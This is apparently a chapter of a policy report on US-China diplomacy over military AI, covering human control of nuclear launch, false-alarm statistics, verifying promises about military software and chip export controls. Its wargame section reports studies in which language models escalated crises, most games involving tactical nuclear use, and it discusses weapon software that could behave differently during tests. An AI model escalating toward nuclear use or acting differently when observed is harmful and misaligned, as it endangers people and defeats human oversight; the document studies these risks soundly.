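| Decision | The leader orders nuclear use or holds back | Under the Lima sentence, a human must control this step |
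| Transmission | Staff authenticate the order and send it to crews, who carry it out | Route messages around damaged links; update targets |

A missile flies between continents in about half an hour, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may arrive in half that time or less. An American president may have under ten minutes left once officers have assessed the warning and briefed him. If software speeds up these steps, the leader gains time to think. But RSIS warned in a 2026 commentary that fast machine output can also leave too little time for deliberation and diplomacy, and that people under pressure may trust a machine's recommendation because it appears more objective than a colleague's.

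China's forces are becoming more exposed to this problem. For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from their missiles and planned to retaliate only after a strike had landed, so its leaders did not need immediate confirmation of an attack from a warning system. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a shift towards launching on warning, before the incoming missiles arrive. Under such a plan, an error at the warning stage could lead to a launch within minutes.

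The Lima wording also doesn't specify when a human must make the decision. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. Once they had switched it on, the system would pass the authority to launch to a crew in a bunker if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and its links to the high command were dead. A government that replaced the crew with software could argue that a human had still made the decision when the leaders switched the system on.

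### Why a very accurate alarm can usually be wrong

An example with invented numbers shows why a person at the decision step may not be enough. Suppose an AI warning system examines 1,000 suspicious events a year, such as missile tests, satellite launches and sensor faults, and a real attack comes once a century on average. One event in 100,000 is then a real attack. Suppose also that the system recognises 99.9% of real attacks and mistakes 0.1% of harmless events for attacks.

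Over a century, the system examines about 100,000 events. It almost certainly raises an alarm for the one real attack, but it also raises about 100 alarms for the 99,999 harmless events. So about 99% of its alarms are false, even though it classifies 99.9% of events correctly.

Let *p* be the share of events that are real attacks, *d* the share of real attacks that the system detects, and *f* the share of harmless events that it mistakes for attacks. The share of alarms that are false is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. If engineers cut *f* to a hundredth of its value, about half of the alarms are still false because real attacks are so rare.

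Now suppose the two countries are in a severe crisis and one suspicious event in 100 is a real attack. With the original error rates, only 9% of alarms are false. The machine is the same, but an attack was already more likely before the alarm went off. That prior likelihood is a political judgement about the other side's intentions, and a sensor cannot measure it. Petrov made such a judgement in 1983 when he reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles. An officer who sees only "99.9% accurate" on a screen has no reason to treat a peacetime alarm and a crisis alarm differently.

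Independent evidence can rule out most false alarms. If a ground radar wrongly confirms only one in every 100, then only one of the hundred false alarms in a century remains. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live American warning system and showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

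A person who sees only the AI's conclusion cannot make such a check, so if they approve 95% of all alarms, they also approve 95% of the false ones. The same problem arises when software merges the satellite and radar data into one score, because the officer cannot see when the two disagree. In all these arrangements, a human at least formally controls the decision.

The 99.9% figure is also generous, since no engineer could confirm it. RSIS pointed out that little data exists to train or test such systems, and that one that does well in simulations may fail in real operations. But AI could also make early warning safer. The 1983 false alarm came from sunlight reflected off clouds, a pattern that a better classifier might have recognised. Software that could only advise crews to look again would remove some false alarms, though it might delay the response to a real attack.

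### Experiments on people and on models

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in an experiment published in 1999, in which 80 students monitored gauges in a flight simulator. Some had a computer that pointed out problems and recommended actions. They knew that the computer was not perfect and that the gauges were always right. When the computer missed a problem, its users caught it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When the computer recommended a wrong action, its users took it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

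Professionals do better, but not reliably. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right in 82% of cases when the suggestion was right and in 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Neither study involved missile crews, who train to doubt their instruments, so the percentages cannot be applied to them. The radiologists' results still suggest that expertise alone does not solve the problem. A leader with a few minutes to decide and little technical knowledge is in some ways more like the students than like the most experienced radiologists.

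In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models handle a crisis. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a full nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and sudden increases in escalation were hard to predict. Nuclear strikes were rare. The model most prone to them was a version of GPT-4 without the safety training of the public product.

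More capable models have not proved more cautious. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games against one another. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in to its opponent. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to compliance.

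Developers have since replaced all three models, and a game with no real consequences is poor evidence of how a model would behave in a real crisis. The models also played leaders, whereas an army would more likely use one as an adviser. Even so, a model that treats limited nuclear use as an ordinary option could influence the order in which a leader sees the options. The Lima sentence would not stop a government from using a model as an adviser in this way.

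### What the sentence was worth

Sullivan justified the statement by saying that governments need to "start somewhere" with basic principles. He said the two countries were now building a foundation for work on nuclear risk and AI safety. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that the step was new for China. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that the American readout largely repeated the previous year's and that the nuclear sentence was the one notable development.

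The UN General Assembly cited the Lima wording in a resolution a year later. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control, and Pakistan has urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse the principle. The Arms Control Association describes a "broad but loose consensus" among the nuclear powers. It is hard to say how much of this consensus is due to Lima, since three of those powers had made their own commitments in 2022.

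One objection to the statement is that neither government gave anything up. Washington already had a stricter rule, and there was no sign that Beijing planned to automate a launch. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues more broadly that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, though none has formally committed to renounce one. The greater danger, it argues, lies in how armed forces build AI into their training and routines.

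The sceptics are right that the text rules out only what neither side is known to have wanted. But they have trouble explaining why Beijing held back for months if agreeing required no concession. Chinese officials apparently saw some disadvantage in discussing nuclear weapons with Washington at all, and at Lima they accepted a little of it. The statement could be a foundation for further agreement only if both governments built on it, and Sullivan acknowledged that he had no assurance that Trump's team would carry anything forward.

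### The sentence since Lima

The Trump administration has kept the principle but reworded it. In a report for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it committed to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association. This covers more steps than the Lima sentence. Congress had earlier set a narrower standard in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, under which AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in executing a president's decision. That wording does not cover the warning and advice that come before the decision.

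The closest Chinese text on the association's list is a white paper on arms control from November 2025. It calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to remain under human control. This presumably includes nuclear weapons, but the quoted passage does not mention them.

Trump and Xi have also moved to broader language. At the White House in September 2026, Xi urged that AI remain "under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. This would cover a nuclear launch, but the remarks AsiaOne carried do not mention nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

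In the autumn of 2025 Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), takes note of the Lima affirmation and urges other states to make similar ones. The Assembly goes further than Biden and Xi did, as it "demands" human control and oversight over the whole system of command, control and communications, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The resolution also names automation bias and false outputs among the dangers. Mexico's delegate told the committee that the text created no new process or mechanism, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

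The Assembly adopted the resolution, which cited the Lima statement, on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it, along with Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations. China abstained, as did India and Pakistan, RSIS reported.

Their votes do not mean they had abandoned the principle. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which also spoke for Britain and the United States, repeated the three countries' commitment to human control and objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament and for reducing nuclear risks. According to RSIS, China's reasoning was similar, and Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first.

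Nuclear-armed states will describe their own restraint but do not want other countries to set its terms or ask for details. This explains the American, British and French votes better than the Trump administration's wider hostility to international rules on AI, which fits the American vote but which Britain and France do not share. China's abstention was milder than the American vote, even though the resolution called for more than China had ever promised and the American commitment already covered most of it.

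The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and were not actively discussing how to put the principle of human control into practice. On 4 December 2026, at a conference in New York, the 75 states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. The United States, China and the seven other nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

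## Why promises about military AI are hard to verify

Inspecting a drone base would not show whether a country develops military AI in the "prudent and responsible manner" that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. An American inspector invited to a Chinese base could count and measure the aircraft and read whatever manuals her hosts gave her. She still would not know whether engineers had tested the software enough, or whether a drone could fire without an operator. A Chinese inspector at an American base would have the same problem.

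### Terms without a test

The Lima statement sets no criteria for "prudent and responsible" development of military AI, so an inspector would have no standard for judging China's tests, even if China handed over every report.

"Human control" can describe very different arrangements. An operator may look at each target and approve each shot. A commander may set an area, a time limit and a type of target, and let the weapon find its own targets within those limits. A supervisor may watch the weapon choose targets and fire, with a switch to stop it. One inspector could accept any of these as human control, while a stricter one could disagree.

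Diplomats in Geneva have tried to be more exact. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, spent three years on a text about autonomous weapons. A late draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, the draft proposes that states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It also proposes that the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, and that its operators should be able to deactivate it in time. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged governments to keep these points.

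A rival could observe whether some promises about military AI are being kept. For example, a navy can see how far an uncrewed boat travels and how long it stays out, but not who can change its targets. A successful demonstration of the boat's shutdown switch would not show that the switch works while an enemy is jamming the radio link.

The group adopted a revised text by consensus on 4 September 2026, so neither Washington nor Beijing blocked it. At a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, China welcomed the result, while Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions. Russia wanted each state to decide for itself what form human control takes, which would mean that no state could fail, because each would set its own standard. Turkey had already stated that it did not read the text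 as requiring constant direct control or the sharing of source code and training data, according to a United Nations transcript. The December draft had provided only for states to investigate their own incidents. In November, American and Russian opposition kept a review conference from giving a mandate for a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

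Even after a strike, outsiders can learn little about how much control people had over it. On 28 February 2026, for example, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, where Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that identified Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, as a likely cause. Maven had processed old data that still classified the school as a military compound. Missile fragments can identify the weapon, but only the Pentagon's records could show whether an officer examined the target or simply accepted the classification.

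### One update away

Inspectors would struggle to apply even an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, because autonomy lies in software. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an observer may see a vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them, so a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one. The Geneva group's chair explained in September that its text characterises an autonomous weapon by what it "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. A software update may be enough to make a remotely piloted drone with a good camera and a fast processor meet that description.

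Watching a weapon operate also cannot prove that a promise is being kept, because its software may behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Regulators tested the cars in laboratories for years without detecting this. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, but there is no equivalent peacetime check for a weapon built to behave differently in war.

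The software can also change after an inspection. Loading new code takes far less time than building another missile or enrichment plant, and one file can alter a whole fleet. Lamberth and Scharre call inspections a weak option until this problem is solved. They suggest devices that monitor a weapon's software continuously, or code permanently fixed in chips. With continuous monitoring, a harmless update on the eve of a conflict would set off an alarm when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. Permanent code would prevent an army from fixing mistakes.

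Reading a military AI system's code may not be enough to verify how it will behave. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no line in the program describes what the system will treat as a tank. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that researchers are trying to translate such networks into concepts people can understand, but have not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

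The same code also serves civilian and military purposes. A model that finds survivors in flood pictures can find soldiers in a field, and a logistics model can help choose targets. Private companies build much of this technology, so a person-detecting program on a military server would not be suspicious in itself. An inspector would have to find out what the army had connected it to.

### Why rivals refuse access

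Governments could solve some of these problems by letting inspectors see more, but an inspector who sees enough to judge a weapon may also learn how to defeat it. If Chinese engineers inspecting an American drone found that it failed to recognise vehicles under a certain kind of netting, China's army would use that netting to hide its vehicles.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models the trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing a state to attack. In the model, one state may secretly arm, and the other may respond by arming or going to war. They can make a deal instead, but monitoring must be likely enough to catch the first state's cheating to deter it, without revealing so much that the other state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, no deal is possible, even when both states would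 be better off with one.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspections for years afterwards. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the Iraqi office that concealed weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein's life, so inspectors who looked for weapons there would have learned how to reach him. High-level American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had something to hide.

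The invented payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma can illustrate the model: 4 for mutual restraint, 5 for undetected cheating and 2 once the deal collapses. With those payoffs, a chance of detection above one-third was enough to deter cheating. If the secrets that inspectors pick up are worth *s*, a side that breaks the deal to exploit them gets 2 + *s*. Mutual restraint gives it 4, so it will keep the deal only if *s* is at most 2.

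| What the rival may examine | Chance of detecting a breach | Value of secrets, *s* | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo: satellite images | 0.90 | 0 | Yes |
| Missile silo: images and short visits | 0.95 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Drone: its exterior and flights | 0.05 | 0 | No, cheating is worth 4.85 |
| Drone: a demonstration on a range | 0.20 | 0.8 | No, cheating is worth 4.4 |
| Drone: all targeting code and training data | 0.70 | 3 | No, exploiting the secrets is worth 5 |

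Satellites can detect the construction of a new missile silo because silos are large, fixed in place and slow to build. Promises about AI in a military drone are harder to verify. If the drone's owner reveals little about how it works, a rival will suspect cheating, but revealing everything will show the rival how to defeat it.

A better inspection method could change the result. If engineers could inspect only the part of the drone that releases its weapon, with a 0.4 chance of detecting a breach and exposing secrets worth only 1.2, cheating would be worth 3.8 and exploitation 3.2. Both are below 4, so the deal would hold. But the more tempting it is to cheat, the higher the chance of detection must be. If secret autonomy were worth 8 because it won battles, that chance would have to be above two-thirds, and the partial inspection would fall short at 0.4.

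Coe and Vaynman conclude from their formal model that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, two rivals could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon and however little they trusted each other. They assume that inspectors with enough access would almost certainly catch a cheat. That is reasonable for factories and missiles, but for military AI it depends on the rule being checked. Inspectors with full access could trace the wiring and code that connect a computer to a trigger, but they could not tell whether a neural network would behave prudently in an untested situation.

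### What earlier treaties could count

American and Soviet negotiators had the same problem with missiles and made progress when they found objects to count. Their first agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, relied on each side's own satellites and other intelligence, which could count missiles because they sat in fixed silos. Two decades before the Second World War, the great powers limited battleships without any inspectors, because the ships took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft, which civilian factories could also make. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies its forces had.

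The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 needed more verification because trucks could move the missiles at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet officers in its own most sensitive factories. The two sides settled on narrower rules. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked much like the SS-25, which it allowed. Fujimoto and Benz recount how experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons coming from their warheads and revealed little else.

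Under New START, an inspector chose a missile, the host country covered its warheads with cloth or hard shells, and the inspector counted the shapes underneath. This showed how many warheads the missile carried without revealing how they worked. The AI in a drone is software, so an inspector has no comparable shapes to count.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel to AI because many ingredients of poison gas are also used to make ordinary products. States declare their stocks and certain factories, and inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague check them. Inspectors can set their analysing equipment to recognise only the chemicals on the convention's lists, which protects companies' other formulas. Under this system, the United States and others destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Undeclared stocks are harder to check. Syria joined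 in 2013 and gave up a stockpile, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Members may also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that early nuclear inspections focused on plants that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. It says the undeclared programmes were exposed by other means or abandoned before they produced a weapon. An undeclared AI targeting program would be much easier to hide than an undeclared reactor.

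The Biological Weapons Convention is the least encouraging precedent and probably the closest. Talks on giving it an inspection system collapsed in 2001. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) illustrates the problem with inspections using a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon in a building full of unrelated commercial secrets. He adds that ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls, also contributed to the collapse. Washington and Beijing have similar disputes over export controls on AI.

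Arms control agreements include inspections less often than the famous treaties suggest. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They conclude that states accept inspectors when they feel very vulnerable and have some mutual trust. The United States and China feel very vulnerable but have little trust in each other.

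### Inspecting only the trigger

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), published by a Georgetown University research centre, makes the most detailed optimistic proposal. It argues that inspectors do not need to see a whole weapon. A drone has subsystems for navigation, communication, fuel, targeting and firing, and a rule that a human must approve the use of force concerns only the firing subsystem. States could therefore open that subsystem to inspectors and keep the rest closed. Inspectors would assume that every closed part contains AI.

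Inspectors would then trace where commands to the release mechanism come from. The drone would pass only if a command to fire can come solely through an open channel from a human operator. If the command can come from a closed part, AI may be giving it. Engineers could put a digital checkpoint at the boundary that lets a navigation program send coordinates but blocks any order to fire. Inspectors would then have to understand only the checkpoint's short, simple code.

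To catch later changes, Mittelsteadt would use a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. An inspector could keep the string without holding the secret code and compare it with a newly calculated one on her next visit.

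An inspector could check a random sample of drones instead of the whole fleet. If an army had altered the code on a tenth of a large fleet and she picked 20 drones at random, she would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one altered drone. If it had altered only one in a hundred, her chance would fall to 18%. But random checks work only if the army cannot restore the approved code before she arrives.

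Mittelsteadt concedes that engineers did not design existing weapons with such boundaries, that openness gives hackers more to work with, and that a determined state could probably deceive inspectors. He also considers looking for specialised AI chips, but small drones may be able to run AI on ordinary processors. He argues that verification is still worthwhile if it detects a militarily significant breach in time for the other side to respond. Another gap is that the checkpoint shows only that an order came from the operator's console, and a program running on that console could have sent it.

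His idea is still the best answer to the Coe–Vaynman problem, because it would let inspectors check software without exposing its secrets, as the neutron detector did for missiles. It could verify the narrow promise that a human must send the order to fire, but not whether that person thought before sending it, or whether a country was being "prudent and responsible".

Later work has not shown that laboratory methods would work on systems a rival keeps secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is cautiously optimistic but doubts that industry's tools will protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control. Much of this research concerns chips and data centres, which are easier to find than code in a drone. *Mechanisms to Verify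 International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that states could set up inspections of military production sites in two to four years. However, those inspectors would look for powerful new weapons, and the report lists political will and loss of privacy as the likely barriers.

Better instruments may even make agreement harder. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology that helps states monitor a deal can also help them spy. Daley extends this to AI, arguing that a state that fears clever analysis of its data will release less of it, which leaves its rival less certain and leads the rival's hawks to demand more access. He recalls the test-ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept rather than on seismology, and the resulting treaty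 left out underground tests.

### Evidence short of inspection

Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for limits on military AI and suggest starting with confidence-building measures. Some Chinese specialists, including 肖 and 孙, hold similar views. In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection from Tsinghua University, they propose that the two countries discuss AI evaluation and safety testing together and explore ways to build trust on military AI. The Shanghai researchers 丁 and 江 (2025) are more suspicious in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*. They argue that American military AI makes technical control harder and arsenals more opaque, though the point about opacity applies equally to Chinese systems. They want China to strengthen its own AI forces while seeking common ground with Washington.

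The easiest evidence for a government to provide is a published directive. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Publication proves what the official policy is. Officers can also cite the directive against an improper order, and a rival can use it to decide what to ask about. A government can evade its directive through secret exceptions or a generous reading of a word like "appropriate", and the American directive openly allows a senior official to waive some reviews in cases of urgent military need.

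Shared test standards would show more about how cautious each government is. Two governments could agree on how many trials a weapon must pass, in what weather and against what kinds of deception, without exchanging the results. If a system makes no serious error in 3,000 independent trials, a statistician can be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors is below about one in 1,000, but only in conditions like those of the trials. A developer could cheat by choosing easy conditions or by deploying a different version from the one it tested. Even the word "realistic" was contested in Geneva, where one delegation asked the expert group to restore it to the paragraph on simulations, according to a United Nations transcript.

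At an exercise, foreign officers could watch a crew receive a target from software, question it and refuse to fire. This would prove that the unit knows the procedure and that the equipment allows it, but not that the unit would follow it at night with missiles coming in, since the hosts can rehearse the scene or switch the system to a slower mode. The hosts can also keep observers away. European rules require states to invite observers once an exercise reaches 13,000 troops. Russia declared 12,700 for its Zapad exercise in 2017, and Western governments believed the real number was several times higher.

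Rules about things a rival can observe avoid many of these problems. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all armed small drones, including those with a human pilot, because nobody can tell the two apart from outside. States could also agree on how uncrewed boats behave near other ships, or keep armed ones out of certain waters. Other navies could then detect many breaches with radar and cameras, without inspectors. But armies would have to give up some weapons that nobody objects to. States could cheat by hiding drones in shipping containers or attaching explosives to civilian ones, and they could quickly reprogram a boat that had kept its distance for years. Such rules also cannot cover software inside a headquarters, including software that advises on nuclear use.

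The most direct evidence of human control would be a tamper-evident log. Each time an operator approved or refused an attack, the system would record the time, the operator's digital signature, the image on the screen and the software's recommendation. It would then calculate a hash of that record together with the previous hash, so that each entry depended on all the earlier ones. At a fixed hour each day, the army would send the latest hash to the other government or to a neutral body. The hash would reveal nothing about the day's operations, including how many there were.

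After a disputed attack, the army could disclose the relevant record and the hashes that connect it to the deposited string. The other side could then repeat the calculation, and the result would not match the deposited string if anyone had altered the record after the deposit. Fuller disclosure would also give clues about the quality of human control. For example, if an officer approved 200 targets in an hour, they spent at most 18 seconds on each on average, which would suggest that they did not judge each one carefully.

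A log cannot show that its entries were true when the system wrote them. A program could sign with an officer's key, or an army could keep a second set of weapons that recorded nothing. The army could also cite secrecy to withhold the record of an embarrassing attack. Logs would therefore be more useful to a government that wants to prove its innocence than to one trying to detect another's cheating.

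## Rivalry over chips, models and AI rules since January 2025

Most American officials who had pursued AI talks with China left government when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day he revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Three days later, he signed another order that made American "dominance" in AI the aim of federal policy.

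On inauguration day, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day. These events gave the new officials reason to see China as a close competitor while they were deciding whether to continue talks with it.

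Trade then took up most of the two governments' attention. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% in April 2025, and Bessent and He Lifeng met in five cities that year to contain the dispute. In those talks AI mattered mainly because China wanted chips that the United States could withhold.

### The Paris summit

The United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but at the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 the United States refused to sign the closing statement, as did Britain. China was among the roughly 60 countries that signed it. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states.

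China gave up little by signing the Paris statement, which was mostly about access and sustainability and barely mentioned extreme dangers. But Chinese institutions also used the occasion to present a new AI safety association, a loose counterpart to the safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up after Bletchley. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". The center still tests models for dangerous capabilities, but a Chinese official who had heard Washington's warnings about runaway AI in Geneva a year earlier could reasonably wonder whether those warnings were sincere.

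### Two action plans in one week

The United States published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan three days later at a conference in Shanghai.

| Subject | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Win a race for technological dominance | Make AI an international public good |
| Safety | Test frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers; fund research on how models work and how to control them | Assess and test for risks; manage systems by level of risk; share information on threats |
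| Incidents | Build federal capacity to respond to AI incidents | Build emergency response mechanisms |
| Openness | Encourage open models, partly so that American ones become world standards | Encourage open-source communities and sharing across borders |
| International bodies | Counter Chinese influence in them; oppose burdensome rules | Use the UN as the main channel |
| Chips | Enforce export controls more strictly and close gaps | Expand computing infrastructure, including in poorer countries |

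The plans overlap more than their titles suggest. Both governments wanted to test advanced models and prepare for AI incidents, and 14 months later they agreed to set up a channel on such incidents. Both also favoured open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) so that anyone can download, run and alter the models.

The plans conflict over who should set the rules. American officials wanted allies to adopt American chips, models and standards as a package, and listed Chinese influence on international bodies as a problem to solve. China's plan did not name the United States, but its emphasis on the UN and equal access was aimed at US chip restrictions and the US rejection of global rules.

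### A Chinese-led organisation

At the Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new international body for AI. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. The organisation's stated aim is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", which is too general to show what it will do about any particular danger.

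Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi presented the organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South", and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 governance initiative. Guterres's presence made it less awkward for Beijing to found an independent organisation on its own territory after insisting in Geneva that the UN should take the leading role in governing AI.

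No major Western democracy joined (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). That September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He was objecting to international control in general, but the 2025 action plan gives a more specific reason for American suspicion, which is that Chinese companies can shape standards through Chinese-influenced bodies.

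Some in Congress also see China's offer of cheap, open AI as a plan to make other countries dependent. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The American plan to export chips, models and standards as a package would bind customers in a similar way. Poorer governments may welcome having two competing suppliers. In talks between Washington and Beijing, however, even training courses and shared software now count as part of the rivalry, although each country co-sponsored a UN resolution supporting such help in 2024.

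### What Trump and Xi left out at Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time since Trump's return to office. They agreed on a truce over tariffs, rare earths and soybeans. In China's readout, Xi listed AI among fields with good prospects for cooperation, along with illegal migration, telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The White House's fact sheet on the deal contained nothing about AI safety, and neither government's account repeated the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons.

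Trump told reporters afterwards that they had discussed chips, though not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line. He said China would talk to Nvidia and the United States would act as a kind of referee. Two days later, at a regional summit that Trump had already left, Xi promoted the proposed AI organisation to other leaders. A year after Lima, only one side had listed AI as an area for cooperation, and it had named no officials and set no date.

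In the chip dispute, Washington had extended its blacklist in September 2025 to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, and Beijing had responded with sweeping controls on rare earths. Under the truce, both governments suspended these measures for a year. China also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, imposed in December 2024, a day after an earlier round of American chip controls.

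### What the export controls restrict

The controls mainly require exporters to get a licence, which the Commerce Department may refuse. They cover advanced AI chips, the fast memory those chips need, and the tools and software for making them. They also cover many goods made abroad with American technology. The Biden administration introduced the core rules on 7 October 2022, blocking companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explained at the time.

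| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New performance measure catches slower chips designed for China; licences for Chinese-owned firms abroad | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on fast memory; 140 more companies on the blacklist | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights | Tighter on paper; Washington dropped it in May |
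| April to August 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, then approval of sales | Tighter, then looser |
| September to November 2025 | Extension of the blacklist to subsidiaries, then suspension | Tighter, then looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the faster H200 | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese-owned firms abroad still need licences | Confirms an older rule |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

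Under a January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), Washington no longer presumes that it will refuse sales to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000. This Commerce Department measure is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800. Sellers must certify that American customers have enough supply, that China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers do, and that an independent American laboratory has tested each shipment's specifications. A new tariff on chips of the same performance accompanied the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

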